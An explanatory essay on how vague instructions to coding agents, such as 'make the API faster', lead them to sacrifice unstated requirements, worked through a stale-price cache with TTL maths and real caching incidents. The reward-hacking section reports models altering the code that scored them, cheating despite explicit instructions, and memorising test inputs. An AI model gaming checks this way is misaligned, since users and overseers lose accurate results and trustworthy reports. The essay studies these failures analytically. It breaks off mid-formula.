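# Vague goals and specifications in delegating tasks to AI agents, with the case of a cache that serves stale data

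## Goals, specifications and caches: the terms

An instruction to an AI agent is underspecified when it leaves open something the agent must decide in order to do what the person wants. Most instructions are underspecified to some degree, but this usually causes no problem because the agent decides as the person would have. It becomes a problem when the agent decides differently and the result still looks like success. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "make the API faster" may get a service that responds faster because it now returns saved copies of old data. The developer didn't ask for current data because they took it for granted.

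### Coding agents and APIs

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A coding agent's tools let it search and edit files and run commands on a computer. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides the agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying the result. Given the instruction "fix the failing tests", Claude Code might run the tests, read the error messages, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. A language model chooses each step using the output of the previous ones. The software that supplies the tools and manages the model's input is called the harness.

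OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, repeats its loop until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, which may report finished work or ask a question. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that, with an ordinary prompt, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. If the request is vague, the agent therefore decides for itself what counts as done. The same guide also describes letting the user set a threshold, such as a score of 90 or above for a web page on the auditing tool Lighthouse, with at most five tries. A second model checks the condition whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if the page falls short. A request for "faster" sets no threshold, so almost any measurable gain satisfies it. Even a required score of 90 determines only when the agent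 may stop, without specifying what the page must still contain.

Some of an agent's mistakes are easy to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic notes that these copies do not cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. A developer can delete bad caching code in seconds, but that does not undo the wrong answers customers have already received.

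An API (application programming interface) defines the requests one program may send to another and the form of the answers. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, treats APIs as the way programs integrate and communicate with an organisation's IT systems. When a customer opens a product page in an online shop, the page might send the shop's API a request for the price of product 42. The API looks the price up in a database and returns it.

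### Latency

Latency is the time between a request and its response. It varies between requests, so a single figure has to be a summary, and the common summaries can lead to different conclusions. The mean is the sum of all response times divided by the number of requests. The p95 latency is the response time that 95% of requests do not exceed, and it indicates how slow the slowest requests are.

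Suppose that out of 100 requests, 94 take 50 milliseconds and 6 take 2,000. The mean is 167 milliseconds and the p95 is 2,000. One engineer speeds up the quick requests from 50 milliseconds to 10, which lowers the mean to 129 and leaves the p95 at 2,000. Another engineer, starting from the same system, fixes two of the six slow requests so that they take 50 milliseconds, which lowers the mean to 128 and the p95 to 50. Both engineers made the API faster, but which one did what the person wanted depends on whether the complaint was about typical requests or the ones that hang.

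### Caches, and two meanings of "stale"

A cache stores earlier answers so that a system can return them again instead of computing or fetching them anew. *RFC 9111*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, is the internet standard that governs how caches behave under HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange messages. It states that the aim of a cache is to improve performance by reusing a prior response.

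The cache finds each stored answer by its key. For HTTP, the key contains at least the type of request and the address requested. The first request for the price of product 42 is a miss because the cache holds nothing under that key, so the API reads the database, returns the price and saves a copy. The next request for the same price is a hit, and the API returns the copy without reading the database. A time to live (TTL) limits how long the system may reuse the copy before fetching the price again. Invalidation removes the copy because the data behind it has changed.

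Fielding and colleagues do not use the term TTL. They speak of a "freshness lifetime", which a server can set with an instruction such as max-age=60, meaning sixty seconds. A response's age is the time since the server generated it or last confirmed it as valid. The test for freshness is then one line:

response_is_fresh = (freshness_lifetime > current_age)

Under the standard, a response is fresh until its age reaches its permitted lifetime, and stale afterwards. This test compares two durations and doesn't check whether the data has changed. The lifetime is an estimate. Server operators generally choose an expiry time before which they think the content is unlikely to change in any way that matters. If the server gives no expiry time, the cache may in some circumstances estimate a lifetime, typically a tenth of the time since the content last changed. A page last changed ten days ago could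 then stay in use for another day.

From here on, a returned answer is "stale" if it no longer matches the current data, whatever its age. This is the ordinary meaning of the word and the one that matters to the customer, but it differs from the meaning in the standard. Suppose the cache saves a price at noon with a TTL of sixty seconds, and the shop changes the price ten seconds later. For the next fifty seconds every hit returns the old price, yet those responses are fresh by the standard. If the shop doesn't change the price, the saved copy still becomes stale by the standard at one minute past noon, although it is correct. A freshness bound is the longest time for which an answer may lag behind a change in the data.

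Invalidation can stop a cache from serving stale data before the TTL expires. An HTTP cache must discard its copy, or mark it for checking, when a successful request to change the content at the same address passes through it. Fielding and colleagues warn that such a request affects only the caches it passes through. The rules apply only to HTTP caches. If a program keeps prices in its own memory, whoever writes that code has to choose the TTL and the invalidation rule, and may overlook them.

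### Goals and specifications

A vague goal is an instruction that gives a direction or an outcome without saying how much to change, what to change, or what else may get worse as a result. "Make the API faster" is vague in all three ways. A specification is a written statement of the required result, the conditions that must stay true, the permitted scope, and how to check each. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, separates specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it. In his usage, specifications range from a few example tests to full mathematical statements. An acceptance test is a check, agreed before the work starts, that determines whether the person accepts the result.

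An unstated requirement is a condition the person wants kept but did not write down, such as "no customer may see a price more than a minute out of date". A side effect is a change the agent makes while doing a task but was not asked to make. Many side effects, such as a tidied file, are harmless, but a side effect does damage when it breaks a requirement. Unstated requirements are the easiest to break without anyone noticing.

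These terms come largely from requirements engineering, the study of how people write down what software must do. Using them for agents is reasonable because an agent's prompt functions as a software requirement, as *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) observes.

### Ambiguity, omission and conflict

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recommended practice of the engineering body IEEE, under which good requirements are unambiguous, complete and consistent. An instruction can fail any one of these criteria while meeting the other two.

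A request is ambiguous if its words support more than one reading. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A typical language model writes code for the first reading. That code runs without error but is wrong for a user who meant the second.

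Omission means leaving out a condition that the person wants. Even when the words have a single clear meaning, an agent can follow them exactly and still produce something the person rejects. For example, "Make the API faster" sets no limit on how old the data may be.

Stated conditions conflict when they cannot all hold. If other programs can change the price in the database, an API cannot return the current price on every request without ever contacting the database on a price request. Some conflicts depend on a fact about the system. For example, "read the database every time" and "answer within 20 milliseconds" can both hold if the database is fast enough, but not if it takes 80 milliseconds to respond.

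Larbi and colleagues show how each fault affects one small task, writing a function for the volume of a triangular prism. When they left out the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that took the base area as an input, which made it useless to the caller. When they rewrote the shape as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model computed the area of a triangle instead of a volume. When their description mixed a request for code output with a request for a textual formula, the function returned both. Current models might well handle all of these better.

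Other researchers define these terms differently. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) counts vagueness and underspecification among the causes of ambiguity, so it treats an omission as a kind of ambiguity. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark on incomplete client requirements, separates omission from conflict, and its scoring rule does not count missing details alone as contradictions. Larbi and colleagues call an instruction incomplete unless it fixes the response to every realisable class of input in every realisable class of situation, a standard hardly any one-sentence request could meet. The narrower sense of incompleteness, in which an instruction omits a condition the person wants, is more useful for judging an agent's work.

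Omission is worth treating separately because it is the hardest of these faults to spot. A careful reader can find an ambiguity by trying different readings of the words, and a conflict by comparing the conditions, but nothing in the text looks odd when something has been left out.

Some evidence also suggests that the kind of information missing affects how the work fails. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks with complete instructions and made six faulty versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, the agents mostly completed the task but violated the constraints. Completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance fell by 73.0. In all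 three areas, absent information lowered success more than ambiguous information did.

The size of these figures depends heavily on the set-up. Huang and colleagues scored the agents against restrictions that the faulty instructions no longer made clear, and included tools for breaking those restrictions in every task. Nobody answered the agents' requests for clarification either, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal could count as unfinished. The 73 points therefore do not estimate how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work. The contrast between the two patterns is more informative, because people notice an unfinished task but may miss a broken constraint in a finished one.

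### Reward hacking

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what a person wants, as response time stands in for good service. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. This definition is difficult to apply because an agent may not know what was intended. The term is most useful when limited to cases where an agent exploits a measure against an intent that is evident from the instruction or its setting. If the intent is not evident, the instruction is underspecified and the agent has guessed.

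METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains clear cases in the narrow sense. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found models altering the code that scored them. On many tasks, the model acknowledged when asked that this was not what the user wanted. Older examples are less clear. One game-playing program drove a boat in circles to collect points and never finished the race, but it did not represent the purpose of a race.

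A person can repair an omission by writing the missing sentence, but a added sentence may not stop reward hacking. When METR added plain instructions not to cheat on one task, they made almost no difference to o3, an OpenAI model, which still cheated in most runs. METR ran each wording only 20 times, and the model is now old, but the result is enough to show that reward hacking can survive a clear instruction.

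Some papers use the term more broadly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes agents that maximise a flawed objective as written, which would cover a cache that serves old prices in answer to "make the API faster". Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use a measurable definition in *SpecBench*. They give an agent a full specification and a set of visible tests, then run hidden tests that combine the same features and add no new requirement. An omission in the specification therefore cannot explain why an agent passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between the two sets of results as reward hacking. Some of it plainly is, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs. But the difference also includes programs whose parts do not work together, which may just be poor engineering. Weaker models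 showed larger differences, which fits poor engineering at least as well as cheating.

Some cases will stay unclear under any definition because, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out, no task description lists every permitted and forbidden action. The paper's test prompts instructed agents to follow the rules of a game but didn't cover how they might use the surrounding files, some of which held solutions. Most people would call reading those solutions cheating, even though the prompts didn't forbid it. It is less clear whether an agent is wrong to give a price lookup a ten-minute TTL, because some shops would accept prices ten minutes old and the request doesn't indicate whether this one would.

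## "Make the API faster": how a cache comes to serve stale data

This invented example uses round numbers. A shop's API has an endpoint (an address that programs call to get one kind of answer) that returns a product's price. Every call reads the price from the database, which takes 200 milliseconds. On average, each product gets one request a second and its price changes every 600 seconds, both at random moments. A developer tells a coding agent, "Make the API faster."

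The agent reads the code, times a few calls and finds that the database read accounts for nearly all of the delay. It adds an in-memory cache with a TTL, so that a repeat request for the same product takes 5 milliseconds. After the tests pass, it times the endpoint again and correctly reports that repeat requests are now 40 times faster. The developer merges the change, and some customers start to see old prices. One of them puts a product in the basket at £10 after the shop has raised the price to £12. If the checkout reads the database, the customer pays £2 more than the page showed. If it uses the cached price, the shop loses £2.

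Another agent might have asked how old a price may be, or sped up the database query without changing the data it returned. But the cache also does what the developer asked, and it takes only a few lines of code. The harm it does depends mostly on the TTL, which the developer never mentioned and the agent had to pick.

### What a longer TTL gains and what it costs

Let λ be the request rate for one product (1 per second), μ the rate at which its price changes (1/600 per second) and T the TTL in seconds. Requests and price changes both follow Poisson processes, which means that they occur independently of each other at fixed average rates.

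The hit ratio h is the share of requests that the cache answers. Each miss saves a copy. During the next T seconds λT further requests arrive on average, and all of them are hits. Then the copy expires, and the next request is a miss again. Each cycle therefore has λT hits and one miss:

h = λT / (1 + λT)

*An Overview of Analysis Methods and Evaluation Results for Caching Strategies* (2023) gives the same formula for a cache that restarts the TTL at each miss, and notes that the hit ratio always rises with the TTL. A hit takes 5 milliseconds and a miss 200, so the mean latency in milliseconds is:

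5h + 200(1 − h) = 5 + 195 / (1 + λT)

The share of stale answers takes one more step. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied how quickly a search engine's copies of web pages go out of date. If changes follow a Poisson process, the probability that a copy is still current at age t is e^(−μt). Averaged over all ages from 0 to T, this comes to (1 − e^(−μT)) / (μT). Requests arrive at a steady rate, so hits spread evenly over the copy's life and the same average applies to them. The rest of the hits are stale. Misses return the current price, so the stale share of all responses is:

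h · [1 − (1 − e^(−μT)) / (μT)]

With a TTL of 60 seconds, for example, μT is 0.1 and the average is 0.952, so 4.8% of hits are stale. Because 98.4% of requests are hits, about 4.8% of all responses are stale too.

| TTL | Hit ratio | Mean latency | Stale share of all responses | Database reads per product per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cache | 0% | 200 ms | 0% | 3,600 |
| 5 s | 83.3% | 37.5 ms | 0.35% | 600 |
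| 60 s | 98.4% | 8.2 ms | 4.8% | 59 |
| 600 s | 99.8% | 5.3 ms | 37% | 6 |
| 3,600 s | 99.97% | 5.05 ms | 83% | 1 |

Caching answers for five seconds removes most of the delay and makes about one answer in 290 stale. Extending the cache time from five seconds to a minute saves another 29 milliseconds. Extending it from a minute to an hour saves 3 more milliseconds, which no customer would notice, and makes five out of six answers stale.

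An agent that looks only at mean latency will still prefer the one-hour TTL, because the term 195 / (1 + λT) keeps shrinking as T grows, so a longer TTL always lowers the mean, even if only slightly. The p95 latency falls to 5 milliseconds once 95% of requests are hits, which takes a TTL of 19 seconds, and doesn't improve after that. A developer who watches the p95 therefore has no reason to choose one over the other between 19 seconds and an hour.

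The temptation to raise the TTL is stronger for products that few people look at. If a product gets one request an hour, a 60-second TTL hardly helps, because the cached copy has nearly always expired before the next request, and the mean latency stays at 197 milliseconds. A one-hour TTL cuts the mean to 102.5 milliseconds but makes 42% of the answers stale. An agent that tests on a slow-selling product could therefore have a sensible-looking reason to choose the longer TTL.

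People respond to the same pressure. *How Uber Serves over 150 Million Reads per Second from Integrated Cache* (Narayanareddy and Pozniansky, 2025) reports that engineers at the company were tempted to raise the TTL to get more out of the cache. The cache then served more stale values, and the owners of the affected services were unhappy. Uber recommends a default TTL of five minutes, which would make 21% of the answers stale in the price case.

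The formulas make simplifications that mostly make the cache look better than it would in practice. They treat a database read as instantaneous when counting misses, but other requests can arrive during the 200 milliseconds a read takes and miss as well. That would add roughly 5 milliseconds to the mean at a five-second TTL and less than one at the longer ones. The formulas also assume that requests and price changes are independent. When a shop starts a sale, prices change and customers rush in at the same time, so more people than the formula predicts would see the old price. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the Poisson assumption on 270 websites over more than four months and found that it described page changes well, but shop prices may well change in batches.

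The result also depends heavily on how often the price changes. If it changed once a day instead of every ten minutes, a one-hour TTL would make only 2% of the answers stale. An agent can't tell from the code alone how often a shop changes its prices. It could look in the database for past price changes, if the shop keeps them, but it still wouldn't know how long the shop would accept outdated prices.

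### Why the tests pass

An ordinary test of this endpoint puts a product into a test database at £10, requests the price and checks that the answer is £10. An ordinary test of the price editor changes £10 to £12 and checks the row in the database. Both tests pass with the cache in place. To catch the stale price, a test has to read the price through the API so that the cache stores it, change the price in the database, and read it through the API again before the TTL runs out.

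Few test suites are likely to contain that sequence for an endpoint that had no cache when people wrote the tests, because the second read would have checked nothing new. Many suites also restart the program or clear its memory between tests so that one test can't affect another, and this deletes the saved copy.

The speed test an agent uses to measure its improvement is even less likely to find the problem, because it typically requests the same few products repeatedly while no prices change. In the formula, μ is then 0, so the stale share is zero at every TTL.

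*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a similar situation. An agent has finished a change, the tests pass and a reviewer has a compact diff to read, but the record may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. A reviewer of the price cache would see a dictionary, a timer and passing tests. Once the code is live, the usual alerts don't fire either, because a stale price arrives quickly, in the right format and with no error.

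*Delayed Updates to Documentation* (2026), a post-mortem by the documentation host Mintlify, describes an incident that shows how such a gap in the tests can matter. On 15 January 2026 the company merged a change that cached its feature flags, the settings that switch parts of a program on and off. The new code returned each flag as a promise, a placeholder for a value that arrives later, so all code that read a flag now had to wait for the value. One place was not updated to wait. The flag read there controlled whether invalidations went to the live system or to the development copy. The program treated the placeholder as "true", whatever the flag's real value, and sent the invalidations to development.

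Customers updated their documentation, but their sites kept showing the old pages. Mintlify declared an incident about 13 hours after the merge. Half an hour later it switched off one layer of the cache, which brought the updates back, and about an hour after that it restored the layer with a fix. Its tests had verified that an update completed, "not that the cache was reset", and the company's remedy was to add end-to-end tests for the reset. Mintlify didn't say in its post-mortem whether a person or an agent wrote the change. The new cache held flags, not pages, so someone reviewing it for stale flags could have found none and missed the fault.

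### Other faults in the same few lines

The only defect in the price cache so far is that its TTL is too long for the data. An agent that adds a cache in a hurry can also get the key, the invalidation or the timing wrong, and the table doesn't show these faults.

Suppose the shop gives trade customers a discount. The address for product 42 is the same for everybody, and the program identifies the customer from the login details sent with the request. If the agent stores the answer under the product number alone, the first person to ask after each expiry determines the price everyone sees until the next expiry. A retail customer may get the trade price, or a trade customer the full price. Leaving currency or language out of the key causes the same problem. A shorter TTL doesn't fix this, because the stored answer is wrong from the start for anyone who should get a different one.

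This fault costs money when the cached item is a price, and exposes private data when it is an account page. *Incident Report* (Cooper, 2026) describes a privacy case at Railway, a company that runs other firms' applications. Railway offers a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that keep copies of a site's content close to its users, and customers have to opt in to its caching. On 30 March 2026, a configuration change turned caching on for about 0.05% of the domains that had the CDN switched off. For 52 minutes, the CDN stored responses, including some meant only for logged-in users, and may have served them to other people.

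A configuration error, rather than a badly written key, caused that incident, but it had the same effect as leaving the user out of the key. The CDN followed any caching instructions an application sent, and by default stored most responses that had none. The applications' owners had never asked for a cache, so they had no reason to send instructions, and their requirement that nobody else should see a user's page went unstated. Railway adds in a support thread, *Request for Compensation Regarding CDN Incident and Data Exposure Risk*, that its CDN supplier had departed from the HTTP caching standard in handling authorisation headers, which carry login details. Even an owner who relied on the standard may therefore not have been safe. Railway purged the stored copies and, like Mintlify, added tests of caching behaviour, but the purge could not take back any page a stranger had already received.

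A careful agent may add a line that removes the saved price from the cache whenever someone edits the price through the API. But prices can also change through a nightly import from a supplier, an old admin tool or a command that a colleague types straight into the database. Any change that doesn't also remove the saved price leaves the old one in the cache until the TTL expires. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer et al., 2024) points out that in the most common design for in-memory caches, writes go directly to the database and bypass the cache, so fresh data isn't guaranteed by default.

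This can be hard even for a company that controls every route. Uber's database accepts updates that apply to all rows matching a condition, such as "cut the price of every product in this category by 10%". According to Narayanareddy and Pozniansky, the caching layer originally couldn't determine which rows such an update would change, so it invalidated nothing at the time of the write. A separate program read the database's log afterwards and invalidated the changed rows, usually within a second. Uber later altered its storage engine so that each write reports the rows it changed. An agent told to make one endpoint faster is unlikely to alter the storage engine.

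Even a one-second delay can confuse the person who made the change. A shop employee raises a price from £10 to £12, reloads the page and sees £10. She may think the save failed and enter the new price again, or report a bug. Engineers call the missing property "read your own writes". Caches can also store that something does not exist. If the employee looks up product 900 before creating it, the cache may save "not found" and keep returning it after she has added the product. Narayanareddy and Pozniansky note that service owners tend to notice this kind of stale answer more. University of Utah's *Lecture 11 Facebook, Massive KVS*, a set of course notes on Facebook's cache, describes a partial remedy. The database sends out invalidations, and the program that made the write also clears the entry in its own group of cache servers, so that its user sees the new value.

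The hardest fault to find is an old value that enters the cache after the invalidation. Meta (2022) gives an example. A cache asks the database for x, and the database replies that x is 42. Before that reply arrives, someone changes x to 43, and the message about the change reaches the cache first. The cache now correctly holds 43. Then the delayed reply arrives and overwrites 43 with 42, even though every line of code worked as its author intended. Because the invalidation has already happened, the wrong value can stay indefinitely without a TTL.

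In the price case, this race is rare for any one product but common across a large shop. Suppose the agent uses invalidation with a very long TTL, so that each price change leads to one new database read. If a product's price changes 144 times a day, the chance that it changes again during those 200 milliseconds is about 1 in 3,000, and the product would hit the race about once every three weeks. A shop with 10,000 such products would hit it about 480 times a day. A test that performs one step at a time would never hit it.

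Known remedies add complexity. One attaches a version number to every value so that older data cannot replace newer data. Meta warns that the cache may have discarded the newer entry, along with its version number, to save space before the older one arrives. Facebook's cache instead used leases, which are temporary permits to store a value. A reader gets a lease when the value it wants isn't in the cache, and an invalidation cancels the lease, so the reader can't store an outdated value.

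An invalidation can also fail, for example when the cache server is briefly slow or unreachable and the retries run out. At Uber, the program that made the write still receives a success message, because the database accepted the change. The stale value then stays in the cache until the TTL expires, which is a good reason to keep a TTL as a backstop behind any invalidation scheme. Narayanareddy and Pozniansky warn that the value can be much older than the TTL. If a row last changed a year ago and the invalidation after the next change fails, a cache with a one-hour TTL returns year-old data for the whole hour. This still meets a one-hour freshness bound, because the answer lags the change by at most an hour, but the reader may get very out-of-date data.

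Stale data sometimes causes damage that remains after the cache is corrected. Meta keeps a record of which region stores each user's messages, and years ago some of its caches held old versions of that record. In Meta's example, Alice's message store has moved from one region to another. Bob's message to her goes to the new region, but Mary's goes to the old one because her request reached a stale cache. Neither region then has all of Alice's messages, and correcting the cache doesn't put them back in one place. To Alice, this may look the same as data loss. The shop has the same problem if it writes a stale price into an order, because the order keeps that price after the cached copy expires.

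An agent can add a cache with invalidation in ten lines, but making one extremely reliable took Meta much more engineering. Meta says that over the years it raised the share of cache writes that are consistent within five minutes from 99.9999% to 99.99999999%, by one measure. To do this, it built a service that checks its caches after changes and reports entries that stay out of date. It also wrote a tracing library, embedded in a few of its major cache services, that logs what happens to cached data just after a write.

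### When an old answer is good enough

Caching can still be a good response to "make the API faster". Suppose the shop's product descriptions come from the same database at the same speed and get the same traffic, but change only once a month. With the one-hour TTL that was too long for the prices, the mean latency is again 5.05 milliseconds, but only 0.07% of the answers are stale, and few customers would mind a description that is up to an hour out of date. The code could be identical in both cases. An agent that refused to cache the descriptions would miss a large improvement with almost no downside.

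The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, works this way, with caches across the network storing its answers. *An Overview of Analysis Methods and Evaluation Results for Caching Strategies* cites one study in which caches answered 97% of requests with a 24-hour TTL and 80% with a 15-minute TTL. It cites another that recommends TTLs of hours or a day unless security or load balancing calls for shorter ones. AWS's *AGENTPERF03-BP04 Establish efficient agent caching and data access patterns*, a guide to building agent systems on Amazon's cloud, counts both having no cache and using a single TTL for all data as mistakes. On the second, it contrasts a cached stock price with a cached company description.

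A long TTL can suit even fast-changing data if invalidation works. After Uber made its writes invalidate the cache directly, it raised the TTL for one table to 24 hours. The hit ratio went above 99.9%, and a program that compared the cache with the database over a week found a negligible number of stale values.

The developer's instruction did not limit how stale the data could be. A working cache with a 60-second TTL meets a 60-second limit without any invalidation, provided it fills its copies from an up-to-date database. In the price case, 4.8% of the answers would still be stale, but none by more than a minute, so the cache would suit a shop that accepts that lag.

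The developer would have lost very little speed by stating that bound. A cache can save at most 195 milliseconds per request, and the fraction it actually saves equals the hit ratio. A one-minute bound keeps 98% of the saving, and a five-second bound keeps 83%. If the shop can only accept data up to one second old, the simple TTL cache still roughly halves the latency, to 102.5 milliseconds.

A shop that accepts no lag at all can't use a TTL, because as T approaches zero nearly every request becomes a miss. Mao and colleagues say that engineers with very tight freshness requirements often give up the cache and read the database directly. Their examples include stock prices for analysts and access permission lists, where a stale entry could let someone in after the owner has revoked their access. Other designs can do better than a plain TTL, but they require more coordination between the database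 and the cache. Whether a shop needs one is a business decision. Uber usually leaves exceptions to its five-minute default to each service's owners, because they deal with the consequences of stale data.

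## Why a requirement nobody stated is given up

In the price example, the developer wanted current prices and lost them, although nobody decided to give them up. There is reason to expect this to happen often.

Premise 1: The instruction names some of the things the person values and omits others.

Premise 2: The agent chooses between designs by how well they do on what the instruction names or the tests check.

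Premise 3: Beyond some point, designs that do better on a named value do worse on an unnamed one.

Conclusion: The agent gives up some of the unnamed value, and keeps giving up more for as long as that improves the named one.

Premise 1 clearly holds for the price endpoint. The request "Make the API faster" mentions only speed, but the shop also wants current prices, the right price for each customer and code that its developers can maintain. The tests cover little of this.

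Premise 2 is more doubtful. An agent that chose purely by mean latency would never refresh the cache, because every increase in the TTL lowers the mean. A competent agent is unlikely to do that, so something besides the instruction must influence its choice. But the problem can arise even if the premise is only roughly true. The agent in the example compared designs by timing them and running the tests, and neither check could reveal a drawback of a longer TTL.

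Premise 3 holds only once the agent has used up the improvements that have almost no downside. Suppose the query is slow because the database lacks an index, a lookup structure that saves it from scanning every row. Adding one might cut the read time from 200 milliseconds to 20 while keeping every price current. A cache could then cut it to 5, but from there every further reduction in mean latency makes more answers stale.

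Some unstated requirements are still met because dropping them wouldn't make the system faster. For example, the cached answer keeps the same format as before, since changing it would save no time.

### The argument as a theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

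The person can change the world only through a robot. They give it a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, and its proxy score approaches the highest value the constraint allows.

The first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. That would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

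This need not be bad for the person, because the named attributes have risen. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is bad. For every level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a compact set (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person to that level or below, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true for every proxy that omits at least one attribute, so naming nine attributes out of ten does not remove the problem.

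Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. Suppose also that none can fall below zero and that the designers reward only the first two. As the algorithm raises revenue and engagement equally, at the expense of the other two, utility climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the algorithm continues until they reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

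With the price cache, too, the first few seconds of TTL add a lot of speed and little staleness, while further increases add little speed and a lot of staleness. In the worst case, the cache never refreshes, and its prices stay as they were when it first read them.

The loss can disappear if one of the model's conditions fails:

- If an omitted attribute uses none of the shared resources, lowering it frees nothing, and the proof of the first theorem no longer works for that attribute.
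- If the floor is high, the attribute can reach it without much harm. An endpoint that returns a list of country codes could use a cache that almost never refreshed, and few people would notice.
- If the named attribute can grow without end and each further gain remains worth what it costs, the person may never end up worse off. Speed isn't like this, because latency can't fall below zero.
- If the robot stops early, it may stop while the person is still better off than at the start.

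Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two changes to the arrangement. In one, the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to implement, since the set of attributes to protect is large and unknown. In the other, the person revises the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, the person can keep naming whatever currently matters most and gain at each step.

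Revision works in the mathematical model partly because the person sees the whole state each time. The shop's developer sees only a latency figure and passing tests, so nothing prompts a correction. The theorems also describe an idealised optimiser and give no estimate of how often a language model editing code will do harm.

### Rewarding one task among several

Economists studied a similar problem in people's pay thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests covered. One teacher in South Carolina went as far as cheating. In 1989 she was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

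One of the paper's formal examples is a contractor who works on a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to the owner if he puts no effort into these unmeasured qualities. For a fixed wage, the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he divides it as the owner wishes. If the contract adds a bonus for finishing on time, he does best by putting all his effort into that. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share of measured performance, the best one therefore has no bonus.

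This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the contractor's attention. When effort on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable one becomes more attractive. For example, an engineer who replaces three database reads with one makes an endpoint faster and may also remove the risk that the three reads disagree.

The comparison with coding agents is loose, because an agent has no wage and can work on freshness without working less on speed. In the price example, freshness and speed conflict because a single number, the TTL, determines both. But it is still true for agents that a precise measure of one thing can be worse than no measure. A developer who gives the agent a benchmark for mean latency may get a longer TTL than one who only asks for a faster API.

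Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one and the rest to the other. In software, one agent might speed up the endpoint while another, judged only on correctness, looks for anything the first one broke.

### The terms a contract leaves out

Contracts between people have gaps too. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but neither exception is written down. People leave such terms out because they can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, or a court couldn't verify whether a condition held. Sometimes they expect to renegotiate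 once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying an AI system's reward are similarly routine and largely unavoidable.

Contracts mostly work anyway, and the paper explains why with a case from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks over the vase because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person hired to move the boxes would walk around it, even if her contract didn't mention it. She knows the owner could charge her for the damage, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. Courts and custom supply the missing term, and both sides can roughly predict what it is.

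Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would judge wrongful. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, hardly anyone will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. The 2018 paper describes an agent that has little information besides its reward. Current language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including about how people expect programmers to behave. An agent may therefore know that a shop shouldn't show old prices, which is a serious problem for Premise 2.

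### Penalising side effects in general

If nobody can list everything worth keeping, the agent could perhaps avoid changing things in general. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective covering one aspect of an environment may give no weight to the others. The designer usually wants the agent to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Amodei and colleagues suggest, among other things, penalizing the agent for changing the environment.

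Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step t as:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

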